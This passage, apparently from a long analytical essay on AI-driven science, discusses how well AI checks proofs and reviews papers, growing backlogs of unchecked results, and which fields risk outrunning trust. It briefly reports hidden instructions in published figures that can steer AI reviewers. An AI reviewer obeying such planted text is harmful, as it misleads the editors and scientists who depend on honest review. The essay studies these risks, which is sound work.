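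More votes on the whole solution don't close the gap. On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, checking with 16 votes rejected 41% of the invalid solutions within the 5% limit, and checking with 64 votes rejected 40%. Extra votes estimate the model's judgment more precisely but don't make it more accurate. A stricter rule that rejected any solution with even one negative vote out of 16 also rejected more than 10% of the valid solutions.

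This table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected within the 5% limit, averaged over repeated samples of the votes:

| Problems | 16 votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition level) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof (research level) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average, OSVerify passed 46% fewer invalid solutions to the experts than voting did, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. Nie and colleagues counted solutions, not hours, so the saving in expert time is an estimate. If 10 of 1,000 solutions were valid, then at the First Proof rates voting would pass about 635 invalid solutions, OSVerify 416, and the trained version 373. With either version of OSVerify, experts would still read about 40 invalid solutions for each valid one.

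The researchers chose the thresholds behind the table using the same solutions they tested on, so the checker was certain to meet the 5% limit. In a more realistic test, they set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and wrongly rejected 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected no invalid solutions. Two of 50 is 4%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be above 10%. The valid Putnam solutions were official and the invalid ones were written by AI, so the checker may have reacted partly to style. The First Proof results are probably a better guide.

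OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens (word fragments) per Hard2Verify solution, roughly half of them for validation. Validation can also improve other checkers. One existing method judges a proof block by block, and on Hard2Verify it couldn't reject any invalid solutions without also rejecting valid ones. When a validator first reviewed the errors it reported, the method rejected 93% of the invalid solutions and none of the valid ones.

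Human checkers also accept some invalid solutions. Nie and colleagues re-examined 42 Hard2Verify solutions that experts with PhD-level training had marked as valid and found that five were invalid.

With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the researchers gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. OSVerify also found an error in a proof of the Manin constant conjecture that human readers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. These results don't show how many errors OSVerify missed.

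### Do models still find only 21% of errors?

*The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, argues that discovery is outpacing verification. It reports that current AI finds only 21% of the errors in manuscripts. That figure comes from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which tested models on 91 real errors in 83 published papers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one.

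That figure is out of date, at least for mathematics and computer science. Jayaram and colleagues tested AI systems on 29 errors in equations and proofs from the same collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55%) in a single call, and PAT found 26 (90%). These results aren't directly comparable with the original 21%, because the researchers graded answers less strictly and left out duplicated figures and other image errors, which dominate the collection. The corrections and retractions were also public, so the newer models' training data may have included some of them.

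Planting errors in recent papers avoids that last problem. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints that were newer than the models' training data. The best systems found 81% of the errors in machine-learning papers and 71% of those in astrophysics papers. Two other tests had similar results. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, by Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), the best system found 72% of the errors across eight subject areas. In Litvak's psychology papers, the best system found 71%. Authors' own mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, but none of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which would probably do better.

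A careless user can still get results as bad as the old figure. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to request a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the astrophysics errors and GPT-5.5 found 60%. Detailed instructions raised the share found by Claude Code, a coding agent, from 29% to 61%. With those instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' calculations, compared with none for the one-sentence prompt.

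The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the type of error. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about unaltered papers were clearly false. But across the leading systems, 30% of the complaints about mathematics were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers. In *SciReview*, another test with planted errors, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, but its score fell to 10% when a single false alarm disqualified a review.

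AI reviews can nevertheless be as useful as human ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, compared with 48% for the top-rated human referee of each paper. More of the AI reviewers' criticisms were wrong, but the correct ones were more often significant. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have helped them by making them leave out weaker points.

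### Shared blind spots

Three checkers that each independently miss 20% of errors will together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of them, or 8 in 1,000.

Now suppose that all three checkers share a blind spot covering 10% of errors. Each still misses 200 of the 1,000 errors: the 100 in the blind spot and 100 (about 11%) of the other 900. If the misses outside the blind spot are independent, all three miss about one of those 900. Together they miss about 101 errors, or 10.1%, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot can't bring the total below 100.

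Litvak found a blind spot of this kind. Eleven AI systems each missed between 29% and 70% of the 100 errors he planted. If all the errors had been equally hard to catch and the misses independent, each error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of escaping all eleven systems. Seven errors escaped them all, and each was an omission, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, for example, he removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Nothing in the remaining text was wrong, but a careful referee would have asked whether the authors had left out unfavorable results.

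Combining different models still helps a lot. All of Litvak's systems together found 93 errors, compared with 71 for the best one alone. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Nguyen and colleagues raised the share found from 72% to 83% by combining six models. But different models are less independent than different people. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human referees. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* reports that leading models from different companies also tended to fail on the same chemistry and physics questions, though these were models from 2025.

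Checking a paper against the sources it cites can catch errors that rereading the paper would miss. Zubeldia and colleagues built an AI reviewer, Skepthical, that has to open the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could also download papers but never did. Skepthical did not have this advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models could already recall the literature.

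### Learning from wrongly accepted results

An unreliable checker does more damage if an AI system learns from the results the checker accepts. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyze a loop in which a model generates candidates, a checker accepts some of them, and the system stores and retrains on those.

Suppose the model generates 100,000 candidates per round, and the checker accepts 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. Early on, 10,000 candidates are new and true, 50,000 are false, and the rest repeat earlier discoveries. The system adds 9,000 true findings and 500 false ones, so about 5% of the additions are false. Later, after the system has made the easy discoveries, only 100 candidates per round are new and true. If 50,000 are still false, the system adds 90 true findings and 500 false ones, so about 85% of the additions are false.

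In general, let M be the share of candidates that are new and true, U the share that are false, s the share of true candidates that the checker accepts, and f its false-pass rate. The false share of the additions is approximately

fU / (sM + fU).

Keeping this at 5% requires a false-pass rate of about 0.95% in the early round and 0.0095% in the later one. The base rate matters for any check, but here it keeps falling as the system succeeds, so the checker must become stricter over time unless false candidates also become rarer.

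Retraining can then reinforce the errors. If a false finding is rewarded in every round, its advantage over alternatives grows exponentially. With a 10% gain per round, its probability relative to an alternative would be about 117 times as high after 50 rounds. Retraining may also keep the model from generating true ideas it hasn't yet discovered. Avestimehr and colleagues show that pulling the model back towards a fixed starting distribution in each round limits this effect, but it doesn't remove false findings already stored.

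*NOVA* presents a mathematical model, not an experiment, and the model is pessimistic in some ways. It never removes stored findings, while a real system could recheck old ones and delete those that are false. It also counts repeated acceptances of the same false finding separately. Still, any system that reuses results without a sound check risks accumulating false findings. A system that stores only Lean-checked proofs avoids false deductions, though it can still store misstated theorems.

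### Where is a model's judgment enough?

Optimists expect checking to improve along with the models, and the progress since the 21% result supports this. So does the validator that Nie and colleagues trained on 1,687 proposed errors. On First Proof problems, which weren't in its training data, it could reject 58% of invalid solutions without rejecting any valid ones, up from 50% before the training. But the training relied on solutions already known to be valid and on reference answers to identify serious errors in the others. Competition mathematics has plenty of reference answers, but they are scarce in fields where nobody yet knows the truth.

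The main objection is that a model adds no new evidence about the world by reading a paper. Access to data made a large difference in *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test based on biomedical studies newer than the models' training data. Given only the research questions, GPT-6 Sol predicted a significant effect for 63 of 104 papers that had found none. When models could analyze the studies' data, they corrected 69% to 84% of the errors they had made without it.

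The optimists are largely right that AI systems can check mathematics, calculations in theoretical physics, and code with a clear purpose. A complete proof contains everything needed to judge it, so an AI system that gets better at reading proofs can also get better at checking them. Current systems that check proofs written in prose can still approve flawed ones, as Aletheia did, so a formal proof is preferable where practical.

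In chemistry, medicine, ecology and macroeconomics, a model can find faulty arithmetic, misquoted sources and conclusions that don't follow from the data. But these checks can't establish whether a drug works or a reform raised growth. Formal logic can't replace the missing evidence either, because the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms from which to derive the answers, as *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) points out.

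Computational experiments are in between, because an AI agent can produce new evidence by rerunning a program with different settings. It can also do so with a robot laboratory, but then the instrument does the checking.

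## Where are unchecked AI findings piling up now?

People, models and instruments check only part of what AI systems help produce. The rest forms three backlogs: untested hypotheses, results nobody has read closely, and unaudited published claims.

Laboratories usually know when they have more ideas than they can test, and journals know how many manuscripts are waiting for referees, but nobody keeps a list of published claims that still need checking. A paper whose data someone has rechecked looks the same as one whose data nobody has opened, so the only way to estimate how many claims are wrong is to audit a sample. Unchecked published claims can also do the most damage, because other scientists build on them, while an idea still waiting to be tested misleads nobody.

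Clearing one backlog can also add to another. A journal that referees carelessly to get through its queue will have fewer unread manuscripts but publish more unaudited claims.

### What 637 scientists reported

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, provides the most detailed evidence on untested hypotheses. Its survey covered 637 scientists in the US and UK, recruited through online panels. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

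DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that 24% of all survey respondents named physical experiments and data collection as their tightest constraint, more than named any other stage. The figure was 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. Only some of the survey answers are available by field.

The article also illustrates how a backlog can grow even as a laboratory runs more tests. Suppose a group has 10 promising ideas a month and tests 8 of them. If AI raises the number of ideas to 100 and the number of tests to 10, the backlog grows by 90 a month instead of 2. Whether the extra ideas help depends on how good they are and how well the group chooses among them. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index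 Report 2026* (2026), scientists are unlikely to pay for a test unless they have good reason to expect a finding, so part of the backlog will never be tested, and that may be the right outcome.

About three-quarters of the respondents said that AI saved them time, 6.9 hours a week on average. Of these, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI output, according to Hall, and 46% spent more than a quarter, or about 1 hour 45 minutes a week for someone with the average saving. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking. Gamble notes that in such fields checking the output can mean running the experiment, so some of the checking time is also part of the downstream bottleneck.

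Nearly half of the scientists also said AI encouraged them to choose safer, more incremental projects. DeepTech深科技 describes these as projects with plenty of data and clear standards, which are easier to verify. If so, some hypotheses that are harder to verify are missing from the backlog because nobody proposed them.

The survey didn't measure the size of the backlogs, so a scientist whose list grew from 5 ideas to 6 counts the same as one whose list grew from 50 to 500. Random sampling error would be about 4 percentage points for the whole sample and more for a single field. If physical scientists and engineers made up a fifth of the sample, the margin of error on their 30% would be about 8 points, too wide to distinguish that figure from the overall 24%. Online panels may also attract frequent AI users, and 47% of the respondents used AI every day.

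People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them 19% slower. Current tools are far better than those, but that doesn't make people better at estimating their own speed. A shortage of money or staff would also lengthen a list of untested ideas, even if AI had no effect.

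### How often scientists follow up on AI output

In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed 580,186 scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT and its coding tool between 20 August and 22 September. The average scientist followed up on 31.8% of requests. A request counts as followed up if the scientist's next scientific message in the same conversation, within seven days, asks for clarification, checking or revision (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026).

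The rate was 38% for writing and communication, and 34% both for research software and for analyzing evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. This is mildly reassuring, because mistakes are hardest to notice in the answers to those requests.

The share of output that scientists check could be higher or lower than the 31.8% follow-up rate. The rate includes follow-ups that aren't checks, such as a physicist's request for a shorter abstract. It also misses checks that leave no trace in the conversation, such as when a physicist runs the model's code against a known solution and finds no problem. To protect privacy, software classified the messages without anyone reading them, so no person could verify the labels, as 许 (2026) points out in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*.

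Liao and colleagues also surveyed 251 of the participants, all of whom had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT. The most common difficulty they reported with using it was the time spent checking and correcting its output, which 45% mentioned. But when they chose up to three constraints on their research as a whole, only 25.5% included difficulty validating or reproducing results, while 51.8% chose limited time or staffing and 43.8% chose limited funding. These answers suggest that many ideas would still wait to be tested even if the tests were simple.

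Only 0.4% of the messages asked the model to do research on its own from start to finish, so at least in this group, most unchecked findings must come from scientists who use AI for part of the work.

### Manuscripts and reports waiting for a reader

Journals keep better records than laboratories do. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that decisions on submissions rose 43% between 2022 and 2025, while desk rejections, in which an editor rejects a paper without sending it to referees, rose 72%. Suppose editors desk-rejected 40 of every 100 submissions in 2022. By 2025 they would have had 143 submissions and desk-rejected 69, leaving 74 for referees instead of 60. Editors would have handled much of the increase themselves, but referees would still have had about 24% more papers to read.

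The data don't show how much of this is due to AI. Growth was slower at the journals with the most submissions. This could be because weak AI-assisted papers were going to journals with less capacity to screen them, or because research was growing as usual and people were looking for accessible journals. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) mentions one journal where submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch and many papers are detectably AI-generated, but one journal isn't enough to generalize from.

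For theoretical physics, the 2026 blog post *Looks Like it is Happening…* counted papers in the high-energy theory section of arXiv, the main server for preprints (papers that authors share before peer review):

| Period | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–31 December | 634 | 684 | 780 | 1,192 | |
| 1 January–1 February | 583 | 531 | 626 | 659 | 1,137 |
| 1–15 February | 299 | 266 | 271 | 333 | 581 |

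The January count rose 73% in a year, after rising only 13% over the previous three years. The post describes these data as "very limited", and part of the jump may be an artifact. ArXiv's search form can date a paper by its first version or its latest one. If the counts used the latest, a January 2025 paper revised in May would be missing from that January's count, while most January 2026 papers had not yet had time to be revised. Recent months would then have higher counts even if submissions had stayed the same.

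ArXiv's rejections have also risen. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, described a spike since 2023 in an interview for Data & Society and called language models "an existential threat to the entire enterprise". But rule changes also affect the number of rejections. ArXiv now requires computer science review articles and position papers to have passed peer review first, The Decoder reports, which would raise the rejection count even if AI use had stopped growing. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as invented references or leftover instructions from the model, also risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026). Both rules may lead some authors to post their papers elsewhere.

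In mathematics, a few companies produce a large share of the unchecked AI findings. Specialists spent about 1.5 working days grading each solution in the second First Proof round. At that rate, one specialist would need about 1,100 working days, or five years, to check the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release, and more if they are longer than First Proof's 12 pages. OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for three results it announced later that month and organize groups to work through them. This approach may suit famous problems, but the supply of willing experts is limited. Outside the Erdős problems, mathematicians have no central list of AI-generated proofs waiting to be checked.

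Software maintainers can say more about what they receive, because someone has to answer every security report. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. He wrote that more than 15% of the reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. The project stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

Obvious AI text explains little of that drop. Stenberg estimated in mid-2025 that about 20% of the reports were "AI slop". Excluding them would raise the share of real reports only from 5% to about 6%. Either AI wrote many more of the invalid reports than he could recognize, or people were also sending in worse ones. Models have become much better since then, and Claude found hundreds of real bugs across 123 libraries. Maintainers may now struggle more with the number of valid reports, in which case the backlog is mostly bugs waiting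 to be fixed, not reports waiting to be checked.

### Claims already in print

Suchak and colleagues (2025) audited formulaic papers based on NHANES, a US government survey that publishes health data on thousands of people. Each paper tests whether one factor, such as a vitamin level, is associated with one disease, which is easy to do with the survey's data. Journals published about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

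Many of the associations are probably flukes, because researchers who test 100 irrelevant factors will find about five that look significant by chance, and may choose to report only those. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for this in 28 papers on depression, only 13 of the associations remained significant.

AI can't fully explain the surge, since the jump from 4 to 33 came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Ready-made code for downloading and analyzing the data also makes such papers easy to produce, as do paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship. Language models probably helped with the later growth, but the counts don't show how much each cause contributed.

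The clearest link to AI is in references to papers that don't exist. According to The Next Web, researchers at Columbia University audited 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 it was one in 458, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277, about ten times the 2023 rate. The researchers attribute the rise to AI writing tools, which is plausible because language models are known to invent references and people seldom have a reason to.

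One in 277 is still less than 0.4% of papers, but the audit detects only invented references, which show that the authors didn't open those sources. It would pass a paper with real references and a wrong result. The audit will also become less useful as models invent fewer references. A similar audit would have missed most of the integrity defects in *Into the Unknown*.

Auditors can't rely on disclosures to find the papers that used AI. Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, but the true share is almost certainly higher. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, told *Nature* that there is a huge gap between how often authors use AI for writing and how often they admit it. Referees use AI too. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study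 had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this. A record of peer review therefore doesn't establish that a person read the paper closely.

### Fields without a count

No field has good figures for all three backlogs. Biomedicine has an audit of references and one of NHANES papers, but Zitnik describes the path from AI hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal", so it is hard to say what share of AI-generated hypotheses anyone has tested, or how the tests turned out. Chemistry has at least one long list of predictions, the crystals GNoME predicted to be stable, but no laboratory plans to make most of them, so the list is hardly a backlog.

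Some laboratories are adding testing capacity. DeepTech深科技 reports that the US National Science Foundation is giving Northwestern University $20 million for an automated laboratory that should make and characterize more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. The laboratory's records could show how many AI designs fail, which readers can't learn from published successes alone.

Macroeconomics, ecology and climate science seem to have no comparable counts. The evidence for them is mostly indirect, from general surveys of scientists and journal statistics that combine many fields. Claims in these fields can also go unchecked the longest, because someone who suspects an error may have to wait years for new data.

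## In which fields would AI research outrun trust first?

AI research outruns trust when people produce and rely on results faster than anyone gains good reason to trust them. Relying on a result can mean using it to prescribe a drug, change a law or design the next study. A long backlog of unchecked results is harmless if nobody acts on them, but a wrong claim about diet can do damage within weeks, even in a field with few unchecked results.

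People can have good grounds to trust a result without understanding it. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by Terence Tao about a cancer treatment produced by AI. The treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a Phase III trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would welcome it. They are right about that patient, because the trial is direct evidence that the treatment works. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. But without an explanation, doctors have less basis for judging whether a treatment will help people unlike those in the trial.

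### A simple queue

Suppose a field produces 100 results a month and checks all of them. AI then raises production tenfold, to 1,000 a month, but raises checking only by half, to 150. The backlog grows by 850 a month. After a year it reaches 10,200 results, which would take 68 months to check.

If a field produces P results a month and can check only C of them, the backlog after t months would take (P/C − 1)t months to check. In a field producing 1,000 results a month, doubling checking capacity from 150 to 300 a month would still leave 28 months of work after a year. If AI also sped up checking tenfold, no backlog would form.

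Sorting the results by promise can leave fewer important ones in the backlog, though it doesn't make the backlog shorter. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 monthly results are important. If researchers pick 150 at random, they check about 15 of the important ones. If they check the top 150 from a ranking that places 80 of the important ones there, only 20 important results a month go unchecked.

A quick first filter can remove the backlog. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 results are correct, and the filter passes 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 90 + 45 = 135 results go on to the full check, fewer than the 150 the field can handle. If the filter passes 10% of the wrong ones instead, 180 go on and the backlog grows by 30 a month. Either way, the filter rejects 10 correct results a month. Authors may also learn to game the filter. In *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science,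 Torres (2026) mentions cases of hidden instructions in published figures that can steer AI reviewers.

Anthropic's employees face a queue of this kind. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents wrote. In response, employees have built tools to monitor the agents, which amounts to adding a filter.

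### Deciding what to check first

Ranking by promise suits a laboratory looking for discoveries. In a protein design competition run by Anthropic and Adaptyv, an AI prompt determines which entries are tested in the laboratory. According to Torres, one entrant pointed out that the organizers had published the prompt but no documentation of the software that runs it, so outsiders can't fully tell how entries are selected.

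Better candidates also make each test more likely to succeed. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 22% to 35% of Claude's designs bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10% to 15%.

To keep research from outrunning trust, a field should instead start with the results people are about to use. If outsiders use 50 of the 1,000 results each month, 150 random checks will cover only seven or eight of them, while checking those 50 first takes a third of the capacity. Within that group, a reasonable priority is

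(chance that the result is wrong × damage if people act on it) / hours needed to check it.

Suppose a health ministry is about to spend $10 million based on an analysis that has a 5% chance of being wrong and takes 100 hours to check. Checking it is worth about $5,000 an hour. Another paper, with a 50% chance of being wrong, might cost one laboratory $20,000 and take 10 hours to check, so checking it is worth $1,000 an hour. The ministry's analysis should be checked first, even though it is more likely to be right. These chances of error are guesses, so a field should also check some results at random to see how accurate its guesses are.

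### Anthropic's scenarios

A tenfold rise in production is conceivable in some fields but not in others. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions with Claude and modeled how much AI could speed up science. The model is built on a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The researchers scored how well AI can do each task.
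2. They used the scores and a survey of scientists to estimate what share of the human hours AI could take over, on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%.
3. They assumed that an AI agent costs $30 an hour and a researcher $95, and that AI needs 0.2 hours to save a researcher one hour. So $6 of AI replaces $95 of labor.
4. They calculated how much more research each field could produce on the same budget.

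With today's AI, the share of hours is between 27% and 52%, with a median of 38%. The table gives output as a multiple of what the field would produce without AI.

| Field | Today's AI, widely adopted | AI does 75% of non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | About 7 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | Nearly 8 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

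Economics reaches 6 in the middle scenario. In the last scenario, economics, mathematics and psychology all reach 15–16. The ceiling is the ratio of the prices, 95/6, or about 16, so halving the cost of AI would double the ceiling.

Chemistry, biology and materials science gain less because physical work takes up about 40% of researchers' time. If every result needed the same mix of tasks, these fields could produce at most 1 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 6/95) ≈ 2.3 times as much. The published figure is higher, presumably because extra analysis can replace some of the laboratory work in the model. Better planning can reduce the number of experiments needed, but researchers who skip too many will publish more untested claims.

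The researchers present these numbers as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts (박, 2026, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the model doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or for the quality of the hypotheses. The model also covers only how much researchers could produce and leaves out how much anyone could check. The researchers' breakdown of how scientists divide their time excludes teaching and reviewing.

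新智元 reports a correlation of 0.78 between how well AI can do a task and how well the task suits reinforcement learning, which depends partly on whether someone can verify the result and give quick feedback. Reassuringly, production should therefore grow fastest where results are easy to check, as Wei's law predicts. The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because language models generated most of the report's key measures, including the capability scores.

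### More papers, but more progress?

Researchers in a field can also publish far more without learning much more. In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call this the "production-progress paradox". The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they cite, stayed constant or slowed. In one survey, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from later decades about as important as those from earlier ones, although far more people were doing research by then.

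Narayanan and Kapoor think publication has outpaced progress partly because scientists can read only so many papers. When too many appear, readers stick to work that is already well cited, and new ideas get overlooked. Universities make this worse by rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish. AI makes papers easier to write, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to widen the gap. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam. In the queue model, the toll booth corresponds to C, and faster production raises P but not C.

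*AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes research in which scientists who used AI wrote more papers and advanced faster in their careers, while AI-assisted work concentrated on a smaller set of questions. The link between AI use and career benefits is a correlation, which could arise if ambitious scientists adopt AI sooner.

Measures of progress are also poor. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one index of how "disruptive" papers are doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive. Their argument now looks weakest in mathematics, where AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved other famous problems, which is progress by almost any standard. It is more persuasive in fields where a hundred new papers can leave the main question as open as before.

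### The case for mathematics

One argument that AI research would outrun trust first in mathematics is that the field's output is growing quickly. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one batch, and few people can referee any one of them. Mathematicians also build directly on each other's theorems, so a false lemma can invalidate many later papers.

Mathematics shows signs of strain. According to Torres, mathematicians have organized a "GRH Polymath" project to extract a readable proof from a formally verified one that nobody yet understands. Torres also mentions an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication whose Lean formalization doesn't match the theorem stated in the paper.

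But the first of these is a shortage of understanding, and people can rely on a properly checked theorem without understanding it. Proof assistants also let checking grow along with production, which keeps P/C low. Few decisions outside mathematics depend on a new theorem, though cryptography is an exception because a company might rely on a faulty security proof when it deploys a system.

### The case for experimental biology

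In biology, AI can generate many more hypotheses, but testing them is still slow. Google DeepMind gives the example of an agent that proposes a genetic lead for reversing cell aging but can't determine whether it works. Cells take time to grow even in a robotic laboratory, and scientists already report growing backlogs of untested hypotheses.

Biology may well end up with the most ideas waiting to be tested. However, the same slow tests limit how far people can rely on those ideas, because regulators won't approve a new drug without trials. Drugs already on sale are riskier, since doctors can often prescribe them for other diseases without waiting for a trial. In early 2020, small studies suggested that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine might help patients with COVID-19, and US regulators authorized its emergency use on 28 March. Results announced on 5 June from the RECOVERY trial showed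 that the drug didn't reduce deaths, and the regulators withdrew the authorization ten days later. AI systems are good at proposing new uses for old drugs, so episodes like this could become more common, and few will have a large trial already running that can give an answer in ten weeks.

### The case for observational social science and public health

Errors in observational research are easy to miss because a wrong estimate usually looks as plausible as a right one. Narayanan and Kapoor found that conventional machine learning, even before generative AI, had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. They contrast science with commercial software, where bugs show up in tests or annoy customers. Flawed scientific results often persist for years because few people have an incentive to correct them.

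The results can also influence policy without passing a test comparable to a drug trial. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited Reinhart and Rogoff's work on public debt when arguing for spending cuts, and three years passed before other economists reported a spreadsheet error in it. AI makes such evidence easier to produce on demand. In experiments modeled on many-analyst studies, AI agents usually found more support for a hypothesis when encouraged to look for it, so a lobby group could pay for a hundred analyses and publish the most favorable one. In public health, a survey-based claim about a vitamin can change what people buy before anyone has tested the claim.

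Yang (2026) found in *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* that social scientists and economists had the highest adoption of Claude Code of any field in February, though only up to 3.4% of those in the sample used it. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers, reports that users of coding agents post more working papers. Seventy percent of respondents rated AI's benefit for writing papers above its effect on their discipline.

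The effects were less dramatic in a randomized trial reported in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), which gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code. After six months, these scientists had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. They were also more likely to use AI for robustness checks (39% compared with 28%), which test whether a result survives changes to the analysis. The extra papers in the survey may therefore partly reflect who adopts coding agents. But empirical projects often take years to publish, so six months is too short to rule out a later surge.

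### Comparing the forecasts

| | Mathematics | Experimental biology | Observational social science and public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible growth in output | 15–16-fold | 3–4-fold | 15–16-fold in economics and psychology |
| Cost of a check | Low in Lean, days of expert time in prose | Weeks to years | Hours for the code, years or no agreed check for the cause |
| Visibility of errors | High once formalized | Fairly high once someone runs the experiment | Low |
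| Pressure to act | Usually low | High, but regulators block most new drugs | High, with few formal barriers |

The growth figures come from Anthropic's most extreme scenario. The third forecast seems the most likely to come true, because observational research could grow a lot, its errors are hard to see, and its users can't always wait. A central bank has to set an interest rate at its next meeting, whatever the state of the evidence. Governments often consult many studies before acting, which offers some protection, but less if AI agents made the same questionable choices in all of them.

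### More capacity to check

Google DeepMind argues that governments should expand the capacity to test AI-generated ideas. It proposes that public research bodies rent out bench space and experimental time to researchers who want to test predictions. It also wants governments to build central, shared automated laboratories modelled on the US national laboratories. Some money is already available, including $100 million from the US National Science Foundation for a network of such facilities. Google DeepMind has a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays for some independent scientists to test hypotheses from Co-Scientist.

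The company sells AI and benefits if people can use more of its output, but the case for more laboratory capacity is sound because much of AI's value in biology depends on someone running the experiments. In the queue model, doubling capacity still left 28 months of work after a year, so building laboratories probably won't be enough without better selection.

Extra laboratories would also do little for the fields where trust seems most at risk. Google DeepMind's proposals to create new open datasets and let referees use AI agents to detect errors are more relevant to those fields. A second dataset lets researchers test whether a finding arose by chance in the first. Governments could also pay for an independent reanalysis before they act on a study, which would cost little compared with most programs.

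### What would tell the forecasts apart?

Researchers could measure the delay between a result's first important use and its first independent check. The delay was about ten weeks for hydroxychloroquine, from the emergency authorization to the trial result, and up to three years for the debt spreadsheet. If research is outrunning trust in a field, this delay should lengthen, or the share of results that are used but never checked should rise.

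Each forecast also predicts a different kind of failure:

- **Mathematics:** journals would withdraw groups of papers because they all relied on the same faulty AI-generated lemma or misstated formal theorem.
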